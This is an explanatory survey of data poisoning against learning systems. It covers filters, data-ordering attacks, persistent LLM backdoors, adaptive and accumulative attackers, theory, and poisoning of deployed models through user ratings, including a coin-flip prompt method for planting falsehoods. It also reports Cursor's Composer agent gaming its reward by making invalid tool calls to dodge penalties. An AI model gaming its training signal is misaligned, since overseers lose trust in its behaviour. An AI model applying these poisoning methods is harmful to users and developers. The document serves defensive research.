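The centroid filter limits how far an example can be from its class average in any direction. The slab filter limits only the distance along the line between the two class averages, which is the direction that best tells the classes apart. Clean examples vary a lot in other directions, so a centroid filter has to be loose enough to accept that variation, which can also let poison through. A slab filter doesn't measure that variation, so it can set a stricter limit along the line between the averages. In tests where the attacker tried to reverse the classifier, the slab filter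 could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

How much harm poison does during training also depends on how hard the problem is. Wang and colleagues constructed two cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the learner restricts only the size of the poisoned examples. In the first, each example is $1$ or $-1$ and its label is its sign. The learner can learn the whole rule from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second case has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. A poisoned example can change all 10,000 weights at once, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

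Tests on real data gave similar results. The attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and didn't know which honest examples were coming. Error rates were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100 features. On the reviews, with weak filters, poisoning could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Error rates on two image datasets with 784 features fell in between, so the number of features isn't the only factor. Wang and colleagues point out that the images are all centred and similar in size, which makes them easier to learn from.

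The slab filter worked best overall. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples usually gave the lowest error, because stricter ones removed too much of the data the model needed to learn from. These results all come from linear classifiers, and the centroid and slab filters need some data that is known to be clean.

### Attacks that reorder clean data

An attacker who controls the order of training may not need any poisoned examples. This applies to fixed datasets as well, because neural networks normally train on them one small batch at a time. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, considered an attacker who has compromised the storage system or the software that feeds data to the model. After $N$ batches with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the parameters are approximately

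$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The order of the batches doesn't affect the first sum, but it does affect the second, which combines each batch with all the batches before it. Here $\nabla^2 L_j$ describes how batch $j$'s gradient changes as the parameters move.

The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's model. Shumailov and colleagues trained a smaller substitute on the same batches, used it to estimate how hard each example was, and sorted the data accordingly, for instance from easiest to hardest. A normally trained model reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual images between batches did far more damage. No model got above about 31%, and most of the training produced little better than guesses.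 On a set of news articles, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect, but moving articles between batches cut accuracy from 91% to as low as 57%.

Rearranging whole batches, the weaker attack, did much less damage when the learner sampled the data afresh for each epoch (one pass through the dataset), reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points. Moving individual images was still very damaging. Even a single badly ordered epoch early in training could have a lasting effect, leaving one model's accuracy about three percentage points lower 90 epochs later.

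Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images, chosen so that their combined gradient was close to the gradient that images with a trigger would have produced. With a flag-like pattern across the whole image as the trigger, the backdoor worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. With a pattern of white lines, it worked at most 34% of the time, against about 10% by chance. The attacker also repeats some images and leaves others out, so this attack needs control over more than their order.

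Recent experiments suggest that reordering a few examples does little damage. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, searched for a training order that would disable parts of a network by making them always output zero. They moved 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to the front of the training data, and accuracy after five epochs was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran each test only once, and moving 50 digits did less harm than moving 20, so chance may explain some of the difference. Adding 200 synthetic examples did much more damage, leaving accuracy at 86% to 88% in most tests, even though the learner shuffled the data.

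Order can have a huge effect in special cases. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained models on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy, while ordinary reshuffling of the same examples reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another order stopped the model from learning at all, but ordinary training barely worked either, so this is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could ruin a training run that was going well. The results are stronger evidence that checking every example individually can't reveal what a model will learn from their order. Order makes some difference to language models too. In the pretraining experiments of *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), sorting the data by difficulty gave better results than shuffling it.

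### Timing in language models

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed attacks on incrementally updated models as future work. The best evidence on timing in language models comes from fine-tuning, to which the averaging example only partly applies.

As with the averaging learner, a larger step size can make poison more effective in language models. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. With a fixed step size, late poison always shifts the averaging learner's final estimate more than early poison does, but the results didn't always follow this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a constant learning rate. With 100 or more poisoned examples, poison worked better at the end than at the beginning, but with only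 20, it had some effect at the beginning and none at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that the earlier clean fine-tuning had made the backdoor harder to learn, and shortening it did reduce the number of poisoned examples needed at the end.

Order also matters when a model learns during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) tested an attack made up of eleven preparatory prompts and a final request, both on ordinary models and on versions that updated their parameters after each turn. For Qwen3-8B, the results within ten attempts were:

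| Order of the eleven prompts | Success without updates | Success with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 85% |
| Random | 43% | 60% |
| Reversed | 15% | 25% |

Updating the parameters made the attack more successful in every prompt order. But reversing the prompts reduced the attack's success almost as much without updates as with them, so most of the effect of order probably came from the conversation itself, which the model receives again at each turn.

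How long poison lasts matters as much as when it arrives. In the averaging example with a fixed step size, honest values remove it exponentially fast. When Souly and colleagues put five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, further clean training weakened the backdoor much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. This is probably because clean text rarely contains the trigger. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) more optimistically treats a backdoor as completely erased after a long enough unbroken run of honest updates.

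That may hold for ordinary backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing attacks stopped working as models learned new tasks, but it introduced two that survived, one of which hides the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another attack designed to last, whose backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model still worked 100% of the time after two later stages of fine-tuning, and 98% of the time when the order of those stages was reversed. An attacker who can plant a backdoor like this has much less need to control the timing.

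## Attackers who watch the model and adapt

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knew the whole stream in advance. Someone attacking a live stream doesn't, but may be able to watch the model as it learns and choose each piece of poison in response, which makes the attacker adaptive rather than static.

Knowing the whole data stream in order can make seeing the model unnecessary, because an attacker who also knows the starting parameters and the update rule can calculate every later model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, derives guarantees against an attacker who knows the model's architecture, initial parameters, data and settings. That attacker would learn nothing by watching the model unless training also involved randomness. Watching helps when it reveals something the attacker couldn't predict, such as which honest examples arrived.

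### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, borrow from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system while it runs. At each step an honest example $z_t$ arrives, and the attacker replaces it with $a_t$ before the learner updates the model. The state is the current model $\theta_t$ together with the incoming example, and the action is the replacement. The attacker tries to minimise the expected total cost:

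$$\min \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \gamma^t \big[\lambda\, d(\theta_t) + c(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $c$ is the cost of altering the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. This attacker can alter every example, but large alterations have a higher cost than small ones.

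The attacker knows the update rule and all the data so far, but not the future examples or the distribution they come from. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods. The first is a planner that uses past examples to simulate a likely future, works out the best series of alterations for it, makes only the first alteration, and plans again when the next example arrives. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network before the attack begins. The network then picks an alteration for any state, and this method can work even if the attacker doesn't know the update rule.

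In one test, the victim was a clustering program that tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, at −1 and 1. Its estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and 3. These were the costs over 500 steps:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of each step separately | 3372 |
| Planner | 1265 |
| Trained network | 1267 |
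| Clairvoyant: knows the whole stream in advance | 1256 |

The planner came within 1% of the clairvoyant attacker. It made large alterations early on and afterwards needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place. The greedy attacker never made those large early alterations, so the estimates moved toward their true values.

The pattern was similar in ten tests on real data against clustering programs and linear classifiers. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in the seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, limited computing time cut this to 20 steps, and the trained network did better. Both methods had 1,000 clean examples to study beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by having to estimate the data distribution. With their discount of 0.99, the limit is only informative if the estimate is within about 1%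 of the true distribution, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

Not knowing the future therefore made these attackers only slightly less effective. It is less clear how much they gained by watching, because none of the tests included an attacker who planned ahead without seeing the model or the honest data. The clairvoyant attacker was in effect static, since it could have written out the entire attack in advance, but it had perfect information.

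### Making a model fragile before breaking it

Someone running a model that learns continuously may monitor its accuracy and stop training if it falls. An ordinary online attack lowers accuracy a little at a time, which gives them a chance to step in. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, describe an attack designed to avoid this. It relies on the fact that one update on a batch $S$ changes the loss on a separate validation set $V$ by approximately

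$$\Delta L_V \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_V(\theta)^\top \nabla L_S(\theta)$$

Normally the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the loss falls. During the accumulative phase, the attacker alters the training data with two aims. One is to keep accuracy roughly where it was. The other is to make the product strongly negative for one particular future batch, the trigger batch. When the learner trains on that batch, the model gets much worse, even if the batch itself is clean. (A backdoor's trigger works when someone uses the finished model, but this one works during training.)

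The main demonstration used CIFAR-10 and a model trained on clean data for 20,000 steps. After 1,000 steps of preparation, its accuracy was 82.09%. A single update on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. An ordinary attack with one poisoned batch and no preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Accuracy monitoring misses the preparation because it measures how well the model performs now, not how it will respond to the next update. The attacker can monitor accuracy too, and stop the preparation before accuracy falls suspiciously low. The owner could recover by restoring a saved copy of the model, but a copy saved during the preparation might be just as fragile.

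This attacker must see the model's parameters at every step, have their own validation data and know in advance which batch will serve as the trigger. The headline figures also appear to come from experiments in which the attacker altered the updates directly, which someone who can only poison data can't do. When Pang and colleagues let the attacker change only the images, preparation still helped, but the final step no longer wrecked the model. It reduced accuracy by about 2 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a poisoned batch without preparation.

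Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, weakens the attack without stopping it. With no clipping, an attacker who could scale up the update needed no preparation, since one scaled-up batch cut accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing. The headline figures are for a loose limit. With a limit ten times tighter, an unprepared attack did almost nothing, but prepared attacks still reduced accuracy to between 62% and 74%. Tightening the limit another tenfold kept accuracy at 77% or above, but clipping this strict also slows learning from clean data.

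*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the attacker's adaptation to the current model to detect poison. Poison designed for the current model has a different effect on an older one, so the learner can keep an old copy, run each new example through both models and compare the outputs. On CIFAR-10, the outputs differed more for poisoned images than for clean ones, and the gap grew with the age of the old copy. The defence then modifies suspicious images to counteract the poison. An attacker who knew about the check could perhaps design poison that passes it, but this would make the poison less effective.

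The averaging learner isn't vulnerable to this kind of preparation. With a fixed step size of 0.05, each new value moves the estimate 5% of the way toward that value, whatever came before. A neural network's response to a batch depends on its current parameters in far more complicated ways, so an attacker can prepare those parameters to change how the network responds to a later batch.

### Guarantees against any adaptive attacker

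Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that covers attackers who see everything that has happened so far and react to it. Guarantees for offline training do not cover such attackers. At each step, the learner receives the attacker's example with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and an honest one otherwise. The next model depends only on the current model, the attacker's choice and chance, so the sequence of models is a Markov process.

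Let $h(\theta)$ be the harm done by model $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the next model if the attacker offers example $z$. For any function $\lambda$ of the model, the long-run average harm satisfies

$$\text{average harm} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\, z} \Big[\, h(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda(\theta') - \lambda(\theta) \,\Big]$$

Over a long run, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, so including its expected change doesn't affect the average. The average can't exceed the maximum over all possible models and permitted examples. This is called weak duality. The attacker's problem of maximising harm is paired with the problem of choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the bound, and any choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid bound.

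The averaging learner shows how well this can work. Suppose honest values average 0, each value has a 1% chance of coming from the attacker, and the harm is the estimate itself. With $\lambda(\theta) = 20\theta$, the expression in brackets becomes

$$\theta + 20\,(0.95\,\theta + 0.05 \times 0.01 \times z) - 20\,\theta = 0.01\,z \;\le\; 0.01$$

No strategy can push the average estimate above 0.01, which is what the static attacker achieved offline. This limit depends on poison arriving at random. An attacker who could save ten values and send them together just before someone used the estimate would move it to 0.40.

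Bose and colleagues tested their method on estimating a 20-dimensional average and on telling apart pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also tested it on a simple model that scored a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, the kind of model that companies train on user feedback. In the image tests, three standard attacks always did less harm than the calculated limit, which is consistent with the proof. The true worst case lies between the harm from these attacks and that limit. The method can also help choose settings such as the learning rate, because poor choices can leave a learner much more vulnerable to poisoning.

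The theorem applies to any learner, but a useful limit is difficult to calculate. Bose and colleagues calculated one only for averages and linear classifiers, and left neural networks to future work. The calculation also requires knowing or estimating the distribution of clean data. Because the theorem limits average harm over a long run, it doesn't rule out a brief collapse like the one in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

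A fixed share of poison can keep doing harm for as long as training lasts. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers a model that learns a series of tasks, some of them poisoned, and treats the learner and attacker as players in a zero-sum game. A learner that defends itself by checking tasks against each other can still converge if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total.

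### When watching helps

Bose and colleagues cite the work of Wang and Chaudhuri and of Zhang and colleagues as evidence that attackers who react can be more powerful than static ones. But neither set of experiments isolated the effect of watching the model, so they don't show that watching alone makes an attack stronger.

In the averaging example, whether watching the model helps depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a higher estimate should always send 1, so watching doesn't help them choose what to send.

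Now suppose the attacker wants a large error and doesn't care about its direction. The honest values will miss the true average slightly, by chance. A static attacker has to guess which way, and half the time the poison partly cancels the honest error. An attacker who sees the honest values first can always push in the direction of the existing error. If honest values fall evenly between −1 and 1 and the attacker supplies 1% of the data, the average size of the error is:

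| | 1,000 values | 1,000,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.015 | 0.0005 |
| Static attacker | 0.017 | 0.0100 |
| Attacker who sees the honest values | 0.024 | 0.0105 |

With 1,000 values, the static attacker adds about 0.002 to the average error, and the attacker who watches adds about 0.010, nearly five times as much. With a million values, there is hardly any chance error to exploit, so watching makes almost no difference. An attacker who had to insert the poison partway through the stream would gain less in either case, because they could react only to the values already received.

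### Adaptive and oblivious attackers in theory

Statisticians have studied a version of this question in which the attacker acts only once. An oblivious adversary corrupts the distribution before anyone draws the data, while an adaptive adversary sees the actual sample before corrupting it. Seeing the sample isn't quite the same as watching a model train. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that online learning research uses a notably different notion of adaptivity, in which the attacker responds to the algorithm's earlier behaviour.

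Some algorithms are much more vulnerable to an adversary who sees the sample than to one who doesn't. Blanc and colleagues describe a program that counts the heads in a long series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the total is divisible by 100. An oblivious adversary can barely change the probability of a "yes", but an adaptive one can count the heads and change just enough flips to get whichever answer they want.

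Nobody would design a learner like that, and Blanc and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can remove the adaptive adversary's advantage in two broad cases. The first is when the adversary can only add examples. The second covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, such as the share of emails that contain a given word. These algorithms need no modification.

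Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend the result to every standard type of corruption. The remedy is to collect more data than the algorithm needs and run it on a random subset. If the algorithm uses $n$ examples, it's enough to collect

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of different things the adversary could turn each example into, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference between the two adversaries' chances of success.

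Their proof shows that, after the random selection, any adaptive attack is close to a random mixture of oblivious attacks. Suppose the data consists of fair coin flips and the adversary can change half of them. An adaptive adversary can change the minority flips to match the majority, making the sample all heads or all tails with equal probability. No single oblivious attack does this, but an oblivious adversary can get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". A random mixture of attacks never does better than the best attack in it, so the adaptive adversary has no advantage here.

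With $n = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an adversary who can only delete examples ($d = 2$), the formula gives nearly five quadrillion examples, before allowing for a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant show this with the task of estimating how many different values a distribution covers. The main clue to that number is how often values repeat in the sample, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats. If there are up to $N$ possible values, the task takes roughly $\sqrt{N}$ examples against an oblivious adversary who deletes data and roughly $N$ against an adaptive one.

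Using a random subset can also leave the learner with a larger error than using all the data. If the averaging learner collects a million values and uses a random 1,000 of them, the attacker no longer knows which way the chance error will fall, and the average error drops from 0.024 to about 0.017. But averaging all million values would bring it down to 0.0105. The theorem establishes that watching gives the attacker no lasting advantage if the learner can get enough data, but this doesn't mean the learner should throw most of it away.

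The number of possible corruptions matters too. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions over infinitely many possible values. A learner can learn this family when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but no amount of data is enough when the adversary is adaptive. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's result, because their formula grows with $d$. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived.

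More ordinary tasks give mixed results. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, compare two tasks involving data from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. Estimating the average takes the same number of examples against either adversary, up to a constant factor, which leaves room for modest differences like the one between 0.017 and 0.024. Testing whether the average is zero, or at least some distance $\alpha$ from it, is different. When the number of dimensions $k$ is very large and the adversary controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the test needs roughly

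$$\frac{k\,\varepsilon^3}{\alpha^4} \;\text{ examples (oblivious)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k\,\varepsilon^2}{\alpha^4} \;\text{ examples (adaptive)}$$

With 1% poison, that is about a hundredfold difference. In practice, though, keeping the training data secret would probably not help the learner much. The test that achieves the smaller number would take far too long to run on large problems, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that any fast test needs the larger number against both adversaries.

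These results come closest to online training in a model called malicious noise. Each example has a fixed chance of coming from the adversary, who knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, much as in Bose and colleagues' stream. Blanc and Valiant prove that this adversary is also equivalent to an oblivious one. But their learner picks its random subset only after all the data is in, so the attacker can't see the subset and respond to it.

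An attacker who sees the learner's random choices can be much more dangerous than one who doesn't. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that keeps a random sample of a stream while an attacker finds out, after each item, whether the learner kept it. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker makes all later numbers larger than each number the learner keeps and smaller than each one it discards. By the end, every number in the sample is lower than every number the learner discarded. If the learner kept 10% of the stream, its sample would suggest that all the numbers lie below a cutoff that 90% of them exceed.

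This trick requires unlimited precision, because the attacker always needs another number between the previous ones. Alon and colleagues show that a large enough random sample stays representative despite such attacks exactly when the set of questions the learner wants to answer about the data has a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on someone learning the answers one at a time. This dimension is finite for cutoffs on numbers stored with a fixed number of digits and infinite if the numbers have unlimited precision.

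The same measure, the Littlestone dimension $D$, limits how much harm an adaptive attacker can do to a program that makes predictions as it learns. Over $T$ rounds, the best learner makes at most about $\sqrt{DT}$ more mistakes than the best fixed rule, even if the attacker sees every prediction before choosing the next example. The extra error rate therefore shrinks toward zero as the stream gets longer. But the learner and the fixed rule are both judged on the same poisoned stream, so the bound doesn't guarantee good predictions on clean data.

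## Deployed systems that learn from their users

An attacker who adapts to a model needs to see how the model behaves and to influence what it learns next. In a product that learns from its users, anyone with an account can do both to some extent.

Deployed systems that learn from their users are trained in a loop. The model answers a user, who reacts by clicking a thumbs-up, accepting a line of code or carrying on with the conversation. The company turns these reactions into training data, trains a new version of the model and releases it. Users' reactions to the new version become the next round of data.

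An attacker influences training by choosing what to ask and how to react to the answers. They see the answers immediately and can ask again after the next release to check whether anything has changed. But they usually can't see the parameters or tell whether the company used their ratings or discarded them. If the company is testing two versions at once, the attacker may not know which one they are using. They can adapt, but they know much less than most of the adaptive attackers that theorists study.

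### Spam filters and Tay

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that an organisation might retrain every week on its incoming mail. Their attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter then learns to distrust. Leaving aside an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, SpamBayes gives each word $w$ the score

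$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of spam messages, $N_S(w)$ is the number of those that contain the word, and $N_H$ and $N_H(w)$ are the same counts for legitimate mail. A score near 1 suggests spam.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word, its score is 0.91. If the word had appeared in 1,000 legitimate messages, the same attack would have raised its score only to 0.09. Rare words are easy to poison because, as with backdoor triggers, very little clean data contains them.

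When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, object that a filter could easily detect such messages as abnormal and exclude them from training.

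An attacker who wants to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, can send much shorter emails. When Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change its classification 60% of the time.

The word scores are the filter's parameters, so this was data poisoning, although the experiments used an archive of old mail instead of a live service. Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that make it less accurate. In a small trial, it rejected all the emails stuffed with dictionary words and no ordinary spam. It couldn't catch the attack targeting a single message, because the targeted email hadn't arrived yet.

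Attackers have also tried to poison large commercial filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not spam". Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them succeeded, so this isn't evidence that the poisoning changed Gmail's parameters.

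The evidence is less clear for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but didn't identify it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reported that Tay would repeat anything a user typed after "repeat after me", which requires no learning. He also noted that Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from its conversations. According to PromptRiskDB, which draws on a public database of attacks on AI systems, the abuse skewed Tay's data, and Tay then repeated offensive language to innocent users without prompting.

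Some of Tay's offensive replies weren't repetitions of users' messages. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for instance, Tay replied that it was made up. But a chatbot could pick up such an answer from its original training data or from recent messages, without any change to its parameters, so Tay is weak evidence that users can poison a deployed model.

### Planting falsehoods with ratings

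In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence. They asked whether a single user with no special access could plant a falsehood in a language model by rating its answers. This user can choose the prompts and the ratings but can't write the answers, so they have to get the model to produce the falsehood before rating it.

An attacker can ask the model to flip a coin. On heads, the model should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples, and on tails, that a wag is not a recognised species. The attacker upvotes the first answer and downvotes the second. After the company trains the model on these ratings, it may treat wags as real when other users ask about them.

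The coin flip matters because training on ratings makes an upvoted answer more likely. A user can't upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives changes little. In tests of the prompt, two models with 7 billion parameters gave the planted answer 47% and 68% of the time. GPT-5, a much stronger model, did so 43% of the time, though Hillel and colleagues didn't try to poison it.

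The main experiments used the weaker Zephyr-7B model and 2,000 simulated ratings, 200 of them malicious. The training method, KTO, learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of two-option questions. After the attack, the figure was 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added "What is a wag?" to the end of the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

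The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. One determined person could submit 100 ratings in a day. Hillel and colleagues suggest that because the ordinary ratings concern unrelated subjects, they don't cancel out the malicious ones.

The falsehoods spread much less to open questions. When asked what a wag was, without being offered two answers, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge, even after training on 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. Getting planted answers even 16% of the time took 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000. But with insecure code, only 200 malicious ratings led the model to switch off an important security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues think it's easier to make a model favor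 a behavior it is already capable of than to teach it a new fact.

The attack was also weaker with DPO than with KTO. The reported DPO effects were 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones, so it's odd that the paper calls them comparable to the KTO results.

The insecure code result is the most worrying because it affected ordinary requests and needed few ratings. However, the experiment had no live users, and the attacker had only one round of training, so they could not examine the new model and try again. A company could search for prompts that dictate the answer, though attackers would presumably learn to disguise them.

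In most other research on poisoned preferences, the attacker has access to a fixed dataset. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that made a model give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word. It also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which models often responded to variations of a trigger that were absent from their training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that relabels harmful requests as harmless, and notes that it may require an impractical amount of poison.

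Changing preference data is a fairly indirect way to control a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only flip which of two answers is marked as better has less freedom than one who can set numerical rewards or write new comparisons. But Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned preference data can combine with poison from earlier fine-tuning.

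### Companies that train on live behaviour

Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have both published accounts of training on live user behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) covers a model that suggests code as a programmer types, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) covers an agent that edits whole projects.

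| System | Reactions used | Time between versions | Checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's characters | Thumbs-up, continuing to chat | About a month | Safety tests, human attempts to provoke bad behaviour, a week-long trial on some users |
| Cursor Composer | Whether edits survive, signs of dissatisfaction and other responses | As little as five hours | Automated tests for worse performance, monitoring |
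| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |

Cursor updates its models unusually often. According to its Tab team, most language model companies train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so each update can draw on a lot of data. Neither Cursor post mentions a limit on how much one user can contribute.

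Users have less direct influence on Meta's characters. Trained annotators supply the main reward signal, because Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy. Meta takes prompts from real conversations, but its own models write several answers to each one, and a reward model picks the best. An upvoted answer therefore doesn't go straight into training as a good example, though upvotes influence other models that help select the data. Meta also removes near-duplicate prompts, which would thin out hundreds of similar coin-flip prompts. No character can supply more than 3% of the conversations, but users can create characters, so an attacker could spread the poison across several.

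*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate experiment on the Meta AI chatbot, in which researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. That gave each message with a heart about 110 times the weight of one without. If an attacker's 1,000 fake hearts all ended up in that set, they would make up 1% of its 100,000 positive examples, even though 1,000 reactions are a tiny share of the chatbot's traffic.

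Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in this data and relied on a separate safety reward to prevent harm. That reward should discourage dangerous answers, but it might not stop an attacker from promoting a product or a plausible falsehood. In a live test, the version trained most heavily on the reward model received 28% more hearts. Training a model too hard to earn hearts could also make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

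Composer also learned unwanted behaviours without an attacker. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, which Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring. Both problems were visible in overall statistics, but an attacker could choose a behaviour that appears too rarely to affect them.

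### Delay, rollback and limits per user

A company that releases a new version every five hours could produce 144 in a month, while Meta's character team produces about one. Each release gives an attacker another chance to see what worked, and a five-hour cycle leaves no time for a week-long trial between releases. But fast updates also help a model keep up with change and let a company replace a poisoned model quickly. They also mean that users are reacting to a more recent model, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to an outdated one makes it easier to push a behaviour too far.

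Delay is useful only if the company uses the extra time. For example, it could hold new ratings for a week and discard those from accounts that turn out to be fake. Bursztein recommends comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of trusted examples before release. These checks are good at finding general damage, but they could easily miss the model that treated wags as real, because its general test scores hardly changed and few people ask about wags.

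Comparing data from different sources may also help to detect poisoning. On prompts from users, a reward model scored Meta's twelfth character model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%, and one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live trial. Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning. Excessive optimisation caused this gap, but poison that came only from users might create a similar one if it affected enough answers.

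If the company releases a bad version, it can restore an older one. In the averaging example with a step size of 0.05, restoring a copy saved before the ten late poisoned values arrived removes their 0.40 shift at once, whereas honest values would reduce it gradually. Rollback is even more valuable against backdoors, which can fade much more slowly. But the company has to know when the poisoning began. With a release every five hours, an attack that goes unnoticed for two weeks will have passed through 67 versions. The company also has to delete the poisoned data, or the next version will learn from it again.

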